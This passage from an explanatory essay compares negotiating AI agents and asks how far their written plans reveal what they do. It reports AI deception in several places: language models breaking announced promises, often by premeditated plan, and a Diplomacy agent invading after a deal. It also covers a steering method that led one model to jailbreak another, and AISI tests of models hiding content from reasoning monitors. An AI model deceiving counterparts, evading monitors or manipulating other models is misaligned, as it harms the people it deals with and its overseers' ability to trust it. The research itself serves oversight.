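Even a price needs checking, because language models don't always repeat exactly what they receive, and a check for exact wording takes almost no effort. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports a tiny test in which a small model had to pass on a finished answer. The model copied the answer exactly in nine out of nine attempts when it stood on a plain line after a marker, and in none of nine when the same text was in quotation marks. The result covers only one model and one task.

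A plan can be readable and faithfully worded but still poor. The formula ignores what the seller is likely to accept. Suppose the buyer thinks an offer of $40 has a 10% chance of success and an offer of $52 has a 60% chance. If the buyer can make only one offer, $40 is worth 0.1 × (80 − 40) = $4 on average and $52 is worth 0.6 × (80 − 52) = $16.80, but the formula would still offer $40.

In later tests against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that OG-Narrator often did worse than ReAct, a simple method in which the language model reasons in writing before it acts. The paper attributes this to OG-Narrator's rigid offers, which dragged out negotiations until they failed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that a language-model judge preferred the paper's method to OG-Narrator in about 85%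 of comparisons. Both papers promote a competing method, but the explanation about rigid offers is convincing. Xia's team had shown that opening low helps against a weak seller, but hadn't shown that separating the plan from the words does.

### Days, tones and arguments

Google DeepMind's Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, used a more sophisticated planner. They treated a short conversation as a game tree where each player's move is an instruction to a language model. The instruction specifies which day to propose for a meeting, what tone to use in a fruit trade, or what style of argument to use in a debate. The language model writes a message for each branch, and another model scores the finished conversations. A solver then looks for instructions that neither player would gain much by changing.

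The researchers also tested whether the messages followed the instructions by giving a language model only the message and asking which instruction had produced it. A smaller and a larger version of PaLM 2 wrote the messages.

| Instruction | Writing model | Messages | Instruction recognized | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of argument | Smaller | 100 | 75% | 33% |
| Style of argument | Larger | 18,165 | 47% | 33% |
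| Tone | Larger | 843 | 43% | 33% |
| Day of the week | Larger | 2,148 | 26% | 14% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 92.9% for Cicero's unfiltered messages. A message that mentioned no moves could still fit Cicero's plan, but here the message had to reveal the instruction. And a wrong guess about tone might be the reader's fault rather than the writer's.

That explanation doesn't fit the days, which had the lowest score even though a day is as easy to check as a price. The model can therefore fail to follow an intent even when it is easy to check. In one case, the model was told to propose Wednesday but wrote that it couldn't meet that day and suggested Thursday. Gemp and colleagues suspect that weekend meetings are rare in the training data, but the model also followed the instruction only 25% of the time for Wednesday and 26% for Friday. The prompt probably included the player's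 own calendar, and the model may have followed that instead of the instruction. A current model would very likely do much better.

The result for tone is more worrying for anyone reading the plans. In the fruit trades, "submissive" was at first the tone the solver chose most often, but the reader recognized it in only 17% of the messages written to it, about half the rate expected from guessing. The solver rated each instruction only by how the resulting conversations scored, so "submissive" could be a useful choice even if the messages sounded calm or assertive. Following the solver did raise average rewards in all three settings, but, as with the reversed code in which "push red" meant blue, this didn't show that the labels described the messages accurately.

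*OSC* (2025) similarly separates planning from wording in language models that work together on a task. A learned policy chooses whom to address and what the message should achieve, such as closing a gap between two agents' understanding of a problem. A model such as GPT-4 then writes the message. The paper judges the system by how effective these choices are and assumes that the language model translates them reliably, but the PaLM 2 results show why that step needs its own test.

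### Plans to lie in Werewolf

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) describes an agent with three parts. A Listener turns what people say into structured features, a Thinker uses them to choose actions and a plan for speaking, and a Presenter writes the speech.

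In Diplomacy, a message that matched Cicero's planned orders was honest about them. A werewolf's plan, however, might be to claim to be an innocent villager, so a speech can follow the plan perfectly and still be a lie. A developer could find the lie by reading the log, but high agreement between plan and message would not show that the messages were honest.

Speeches also have no equivalent of Diplomacy's list of legal orders. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) builds such a list from the agent's own games. It converts each speech into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar speeches into a fixed number of strategies. An algorithm from game theory can then choose among the groups. Further training adjusts the language model, and new rounds expand the list. Votes and secret actions don't need grouping because the game already limits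 them to a few options.

The groups make planning possible, but they have no names. To learn what strategy 7 means, a person would have to read a sample of its speeches and guess what they have in common. A newer Werewolf agent, described in *Beyond What to Say* (2026), instead writes "inner thoughts" of up to 25 words to guide its speeches. These are easy to read, but the agent composes them itself rather than choosing from a fixed list.

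### Steering that nobody can read

In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a list of 64 numbers as their control instead of readable labels, although they cite acts like "propose(price=125)" as evidence that a small set of controls can steer a conversation.

The language model first reads the conversation, and the planner, a small neural network, takes the model's internal summary *h* of it. The planner π outputs the 64 numbers, and a fixed matrix *W* converts them into two artificial tokens that go in front of the conversation *e*. The next message is then a sample from

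*P*(message | π(*h*)*W*, *e*).

As with Cicero, reinforcement learning changes only the planner, which protects the language model's English.

The method was effective at steering dialogue in two experiments. On Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations that GPT-4 scores, it raised a small Llama model from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 itself scored 3.53 as a player, and the gap between it and the steered Llama model is well within the margin of error. In the second experiment, the planner steered one model to talk another into answering harmful requests over several turns. The attacker succeeded with 46 of 159 requests, up from 8 without steering.

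Someone watching that attack would see ordinary-looking messages. Replacing the 64 numbers would show that they help cause each message, but nobody could say whether a message agreed with them, because they have no meaning apart from their effects. Li and colleagues leave open whether the numbers have any structure that people could interpret. Finding it would require the after-the-fact analysis that Cicero's intent was meant to avoid. An explicit plan to move from a harmless question to a harmful one by the third turn would have been far easier to catch.

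### Trade terms that a program can check

The recent system closest in design to Cicero is TACTIC, an agent for simulated trade talks among six countries, which *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) introduced in October. Its intent has four parts: the product to focus on, the main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. A language model fills these in from the country's situation, past deals and a short profile of the other side. The model then writes the messages and, when appropriate, a formal proposal about tariffs or shares of trade.

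In TACTIC, the same model writes both the plan and the messages, much as in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), where negotiators complete a trade plan before speaking. Unlike those negotiators, TACTIC uses ordinary code to check each proposal before the agent signs it. The code confirms that the trade route exists, the importer and exporter are not reversed, the values are allowed, and the terms fit the current intent. If the plan limits a tariff cut to five points and the proposal offers eight, the code can block it.

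This check covers only the proposal, not the conversation around it. The agent can still promise to "look favorably" on a partner's exports, because that promise contains no terms to check. Kong and colleagues describe a related problem, the superficial agreement trap, in which both sides warmly agree on market access but never produce terms that the simulation can carry out. They don't report how often TACTIC's ordinary messages matched its intents.

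Signed terms take effect automatically, so a country can't promise one tariff and impose another, whereas Cicero could promise support and then attack. A buyer can still receive less than it agreed to, however. If a supplier can ship 100 units and two buyers with equal priority have valid agreements for 80 and 70, they receive about 53 and 47. Neither the plan nor the message behind each deal was false, but each plan covered only two of the three countries involved. Cicero's intents also covered only two players at a time.

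TACTIC averaged 68.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's index of economic health, compared with 57.1 for an agent that only reasoned step by step before acting. The explicit plan may not account for most of this gap. When the researchers added the agent's parts one at a time, planning raised the score from 59.0 to 63.9, and other parts contributed similar amounts. They tried only one order, so 4.9 points is a rough estimate of the plan's contribution. They also designed the agent and the benchmark together, and acknowledge that the advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining.

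*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to test negotiators against a simulated buyer or seller, which has a hidden limit price, a level of urgency and a stance. On each turn, before the message is worded, a program chooses whether to accept, reject or make an offer, sets the price, and selects cues for the message's mood and posture. The wording expresses these choices but can't change the decision or the price. Because the evaluators know everything behind the partner's behavior, they can tell whether a negotiator lost money because it misread the partner or because it used correct information badly.

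These intents include tone, which Meta's team left out of Cicero's. Tone is easier to include here because the program only has to follow its specification, not work out which tone would help it win. In some versions of the test, the cues are designed to reveal little. Nearly all of the 13 language models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated closed deals when a deal was possible, but they differed widely in how much they gained and how well they read the partner.

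### Strategy inside the language model

Developers have less need to separate planning from wording than they did in 2018 or 2022, because they can now train language models directly for results without ruining the models' English. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models as negotiators, with no separate planner. The models learned to reject offers and set firm limits while staying polite. The share of messages containing phrases like "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in Craigslist bargaining and from 2% to 43% in a job-interview negotiation.

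Readers can understand these messages, but they can't tell whether a "final offer" is final. The model may have learned to use the phrase because it works, whether or not it then holds to the offer. A separate plan would help readers check. If OG-Narrator's buyer called its opening $40 a final offer, the formula would show that it planned to offer $44 on the next turn. The trained models have no such record, and they wrote less private reasoning after training than before.

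### What the design needs

All the readable planners choose from a small set of options or fill in a form with a few blanks. Cicero compared 35 sets of orders per player, and the Craigslist agents had fewer than ten kinds of act. This makes planning manageable, but the plan leaves out anything that doesn't fit the list, such as the free delivery of the television. Grouping past utterances can produce a list for open conversation, but the options in it have no names.

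The planner also needs a value for each option. Unlike Diplomacy, most conversations have no score, so Gemp and colleagues used a language model to assign one. Their larger model got the sign of the reward wrong in 2% of test fruit trades and 12% of test meetings, while the smaller one did so in more than 40% of both. In one case, the larger model's output stated that the players had reached no agreement, but then scored an invented trade of six kiwis for four blueberries. Errors like these could lead a planner to choose a bad option, even if it recorded its choice clearly.

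The need for labeled data is the requirement that has changed most since 2022. Cicero's dialogue model had to learn from millions of labeled messages, but a current language model can take an intent as a written instruction, so developers can often skip the labeling. Checking whether a message follows its intent still requires recovering the intent from the text. A few lines of code can extract a price, but identifying a tone requires a classifier or human raters, whose mistakes limit what the check can show.

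Buying goods, scheduling meetings and negotiating tariffs meet these conditions fairly well. Teaching, which Meta's team suggested as another use for the method, meets them only in part. If a tutor plans to set exercise 12 next, it is easy to check whether the tutor's message matches that plan, and past results might show how much pupils learn from the exercise. A plan to encourage a discouraged pupil has the same problem as "build trust", though encouragement may matter more than the choice of exercise to whether the pupil keeps going.

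## Language-model agents that write their own plans

Most current agents have no separate planner. One language model reasons in writing, sends the messages and chooses the actions, so any recorded plan is one the model wrote. In Diplomacy, that plan might be "keep Germany friendly until Munich is empty, then attack". Cicero's intents couldn't express a condition like that, a motive or anything beyond the next turn.

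The plan can also influence what comes after it, because the model reads its own text as it continues. If *x* is the model's input, *r* its reasoning, *m* its message and *a* its action, the model produces them in sequence:

*P*(*r*, *m*, *a* | *x*) = *P*(*r* | *x*) *P*(*m* | *x*, *r*) *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*, *m*).

The terms for the message and the action condition on both the original input and the reasoning. The formula still holds if the model would write the same message whatever it had reasoned. In that case, *P*(*m* | *x*, *r*) doesn't depend on *r*, and the reasoning comes before the message without helping to cause it.

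Cicero's dialogue model also had inputs besides the intent. But a search chose Cicero's own orders for the turn, and Cicero played the orders in its latest intent. Nothing comparable ties a language model's private plan to what it does next.

Another difference is that Cicero's dialogue model was never trained with rewards, whereas developers now commonly reward language models for their answers and actions. Such a model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the reasons why written reasoning might stop being informative.

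### Diplomacy with a private diary

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including messages, without special training. The software turns the board into text and lists the legal moves. In the main tests, the model under study played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and each turn had three rounds of messages.

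Each model kept a private diary and, after exchanging messages, filled in a form with a summary of the talks, its goals, and a rating of every other player from enemy to ally. The form also had a field named "intent", whose instructions asked for the moves the model had agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". The instructions also warned that the model would not see the full conversation when it chose its orders, so it had to write down whatever it would need.

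This form calls for a direct statement of whether the player means to keep its word, which Cicero never recorded. Cicero's intent existed before the message and helped produce it, whereas a model fills in this form after the messages it summarizes. The form can therefore affect the orders and any later messages, but it can't have caused the earlier ones.

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues compared the messages with the orders, without using the intent field. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. They tested four models in eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 51.2%. The table gives the share broken for each kind of promise.

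| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

(These are shares of promises, so they can't be set beside Cicero's rate of under 1%, which is a share of all messages.)

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would limit their freedom. Lack of skill explains much of the pattern at least as well. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. Before the researchers rewrote its instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Supporting another country takes a correctly written order, and the models had to work out those orders themselves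 because the list of possible orders left out support for other players' units. In the main tests, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

The differences between models fit this reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 broke promises of joint attacks about equally often, and promises of support nearly equally often. They differed mostly on promises of restraint, where Kimi-K2's rates were more than two and a half times as high. Attacking a neighbor after promising not to is hard to do by mistake, so those two columns are probably better evidence of deliberate promise-breaking than the overall averages are.

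The judges add uncertainty. The first judge generously counted phrases like "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible commitments. On 50 messages, copies of GPT-4o at three different settings agreed 84% of the time, but the published kappa of 0.5 implies chance agreement of about 68%. The check also compares GPT-4o only with itself, so a mistake shared by all the copies would count as agreement.

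In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies or face war. In return, it offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy complied. Three turns later, France invaded. Its diary entry gives a reason for the attack, "Moving A TUS to ROM disrupts Italy's southern holdings", and adds that a fleet can support the move.

The entry contains the order and a military reason for it, which is more than Cicero's intent would have contained. But the published excerpt doesn't mention the agreement with Italy. Duffy and colleagues present the entry as evidence of calculated aggression, and it does show that France chose the attack deliberately, but not whether France was already planning it when it made the offer. The entry from the turn when France made the offer would be better evidence of that, particularly the model's answer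 about whether it intended to keep the deal.

Agreements may also have held some models back. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the study's scoring system. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that o3, which stayed on good terms with its neighbors, became reluctant to take territory from them. All these models are now well over a year old, and current ones may behave quite differently.

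### Plans, announcements and actions in simpler games

Jerick Shi tested newer models in *The Structure of Deception* (2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, using games simple enough that promises need no interpretation. A player announces an action, such as ordering a cheap meal, and then either does it or doesn't.

In the first experiment, nine models each received the rules of six classic games and a list of what every player had announced. Shi assigned the announcements, including the model's own, and the model then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, but 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

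GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored, on a five-point scale, how aware each model seemed of departing from what it had announced. The lowest score meant that the reasoning didn't mention the announcement at all, which was true of 18.6% of the broken promises from one Qwen3 model and 83.3% of those from GPT-5 mini. For most of the models, most broken promises got one of the two lowest scores, meaning the reasoning never acknowledged a change from the announcement.

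The reasoning may have been accurate even though it left out the promises. The models hadn't chosen these promises, and an announcement that can be broken without penalty doesn't affect the choice of a model that only maximizes its payoff. If the promises played no part in the decision, leaving them out wasn't concealment. The other players would still have received a false announcement, though, and someone searching the reasoning for signs of a lie would find none.

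The second experiment let the models make their own promises, and it comes closer to the comparison that Cicero's intents allow. Five copies of a model played ten rounds together. In each round, every copy first wrote a private plan stating its intended action and announcement. The copies then made their announcements in turn, and acted after all the announcements were made. Shi counted a broken announcement as premeditated if it already differed from the action in the private plan.

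The last column of the table gives the share of rounds in which a model's plan matched its announcement but its action matched neither. This share equals *B*(1 − *R*), where *B* is the share of announcements that the model broke and *R* is the share of broken announcements that were premeditated. Shi doesn't report it for most games. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player accepts a smaller one.

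| Game | Model | Announcements broken | Premeditated share of those | Plan and announcement agreed, action differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 98.1% | 0.5% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 27.9% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | 87.0% | 8.5% |
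| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

In the restaurant scenario, the models wrote in their private plans that they would announce the cheap meal but order the expensive one, and then did so. Anyone who could read the plans could have predicted nearly every broken promise.

In about a third of all rounds of the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 announced the action it had planned and then took the other one. Comparing its announcements with its plans would not have caught any of these cases. According to Shi, GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern because it intended to volunteer until it saw that others had volunteered too, which made its own sacrifice unnecessary. Cicero failed in the same way when it changed its plan between sending a message and the deadline.

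Across all six games, the three models broke about 49% of their announcements, and about 79% of the broken ones were premeditated. One passage in the thesis puts premeditation above 96%, but the detailed results reach that level only in the Diner's Dilemma and for Llama in one other game. The variation matters more than the average. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in 1,000 decisions, so a single dishonesty rate for a model would mean very little.

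Shi warns that the private plan is also text the model writes and may not reflect how the model decides. The close match at the restaurant shows that the plans predicted the actions there, but not that the models would have acted differently without writing them.

The models also rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5 after every round. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, trust rose to about 4 even though both kept ordering the expensive meal, which they had started announcing truthfully. The ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that the two were cooperating.

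In a third experiment, agents gathered resources and could write to each other freely, with no announcements required. Among agents with competing goals, 24.65% of the deception was premeditated. In almost all of that, the agent planned to withhold something and then sent no message. Comparing messages with plans can catch this only if the comparison includes messages the agent decided not to send. Cicero's silences, which one of its developers described, raised the same difficulty.

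### How much written reasoning reveals

Outside games, researchers study the same question under the name monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

A model's written reasoning has been some of the best evidence available about its plans. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in the method, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and that development choices could make it stop working.

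A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. This is a good test because the researchers can rerun the question without the hint, so they know what caused the answer. Changing Cicero's intent and leaving everything else alone is the same kind of experiment.

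A model's reasoning can also reliably show the steps it took to reach an answer without showing why it gave that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats these as separate questions. A Diplomacy model might have to write out who supports whom to find an attack that works. Its reasoning would then accurately record the calculation, but could still leave out why the model picked Austria as the target.

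Several findings from 2026 suggest that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. In March, OpenAI described it as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, The Stack was quoting OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

One reason is that models need written reasoning less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the institute's pre-release tests of new models. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for the earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes.

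AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the test measures ability, and the report has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

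OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more it can do without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling its contents, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and the ability to work without written reasoning.

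If that link holds, written reasoning can lose value without anyone doing anything wrong, because the first stage of training is meant to make models better at predicting text. Cicero's design has no equivalent problem, since a better dialogue model would still have received its moves from the planner.

### One exchange, two records

Suppose an agent playing Italy has an army in Venice, next to Austria's fleet in Trieste. It writes to Austria that this army will hold this spring while Italy's other units go to fight Turkey, so Austria can safely move the fleet out.

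Cicero's intent might have the army holding in Venice, Italy's other units heading south, and Austria's fleet moving from Trieste to Albania. A reader can see from this that Trieste is safe this turn and that Cicero's preferred move for Austria is to leave it. If the intent instead contained "VEN - TRI", an order to move the army from Venice to Trieste, the reader would know immediately that the message was false.

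But the planner may rate this position highly because an empty Trieste would be easy to take in the fall. The log would show this only as a slightly higher expected score. The intent's orders for the fall come from a model of what people usually discuss, and after a friendly message those orders would probably be friendly too. The reader could conclude that Italy wanted peace with Austria when Cicero was one turn away from attacking.

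Suppose the agent playing Italy is a language model, and its private note reads "Hold Venice this spring so Austria trusts me, then take Trieste in the fall." This note explains the message much better than Cicero's intent does, because it covers two turns, what Austria is supposed to believe, and why Italy is keeping its promise for now. The message would look honest if checked against the spring orders, and only the note shows that it is part of a planned attack.

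The note could instead read "Austria is a useful ally, so I'll hold Venice and concentrate on Turkey." If the model then attacks Trieste the same turn, the reader can tell that the note was wrong, but not why. The model may have changed its plan after writing the note, or it may have written the note only because similar text usually accompanies a friendly message.

A misleading note is harder to notice when the army does stay in Venice. The real reason might be that an Austrian army in Vienna could defend Trieste, so an attack would fail. The note matches the orders, so the reader believes in a friendship that had no influence on the decision and won't last once the army leaves Vienna.

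Cicero's record is more reliable than the language model's note but covers only a narrow subject, so the main risk is that a reader will mistake it for the whole plan. The note covers nearly everything a reader would want to know, but it may not be true.

Researchers could test whether a model's diary affects its orders by editing the diary. In Duffy and colleagues' software, the prompt for choosing orders includes recent diary entries, so someone could replace "take Trieste in the fall" with "leave Austria alone", run the turn a hundred times and count the attacks. If there were fewer attacks than with the original entry, that would show that the diary affects the orders. It wouldn't prove that the original entry gave the model's real reasons, because a model may follow any plan in its diary, even one someone else wrote.

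### Declaring an intent and checking it

A hybrid of the two designs would have the language model fill in a form similar to Cicero's intent before each message. The form would list the orders the model plans to play, the orders it is trying to get the recipient to play, any promise the message makes, and the message's purpose. A program could then check that the orders are legal and compare the form with both the message and the orders the model finally submits.

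This would take far less work than building Cicero, and it would cover subjects for which no planner exists. Parts of it are already in use. Duffy and colleagues' form includes a question about whether the model intends to keep its agreements, and the trade agent TACTIC uses ordinary code to check its formal proposals against its declared plan.

The simplest check would flag every announcement that differed from the private plan. In Shi's second experiment, this would have caught about 79% of the broken promises before the model acted, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In practice the share would probably be lower, because Shi's models lost nothing by writing down that they were going to break a promise. If a program blocked their messages whenever they wrote this, further training under that program could teach them to write more acceptable plans without making them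 more honest.

The main objection is that a capable model can fill in the form correctly without the form determining what it does. AISI's results make this hard to dismiss. Players in Cicero's league had five minutes to negotiate each turn. A model that can work through a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing anything down may well be able to plan a turn of Diplomacy the same way, although skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. The model would then fill in the form while following a plan it never wrote down.

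The program can make the agent's orders match its written plan by submitting the orders in the form directly and giving the model no other way to move. If the form contains "VEN H", the army stays in Venice, whatever the model worked out privately. The model could revise the form when new messages arrived, but the program would log each revision, so an overseer could see if the plan had changed after a promise. Submitting the orders directly restores the strongest feature of Cicero's design, and it would work for any action that a program can carry out from a written description, such as a payment or a signed contract.

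It does nothing for the purpose of a message, because no program can carry out a purpose. Training might help there. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report on a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning *r* and output *y* is the average of

log [*P*(*y* | *x*, *r*) / *P*(*y* | *x*)].

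If an attack on Trieste has a 25% chance given the board alone and a 90% chance given the board and the note, the note contributes log(0.90/0.25), or about 1.3 nats, whereas a note that leaves the chance at 25% contributes nothing. The method needs no labeled examples, and because it doesn't train against a monitor, it avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a particular one. The researchers made the reasoning of three models less informative, each in a different way, and the method improved monitorability in all three. It also made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models whose reasoning was intact.

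This is the most direct response so far to the worry that a model's behavior won't match its plan, since it trains the two to match. But it rewards reasoning for predicting the output, and a false reason can predict an action as well as a true one. For example, "attack Trieste, because Austria lied to me" and "attack Trieste, because it's empty" both predict the attack with almost complete certainty. An overseer deciding whether to let the agent negotiate again would need to know which reason was true.
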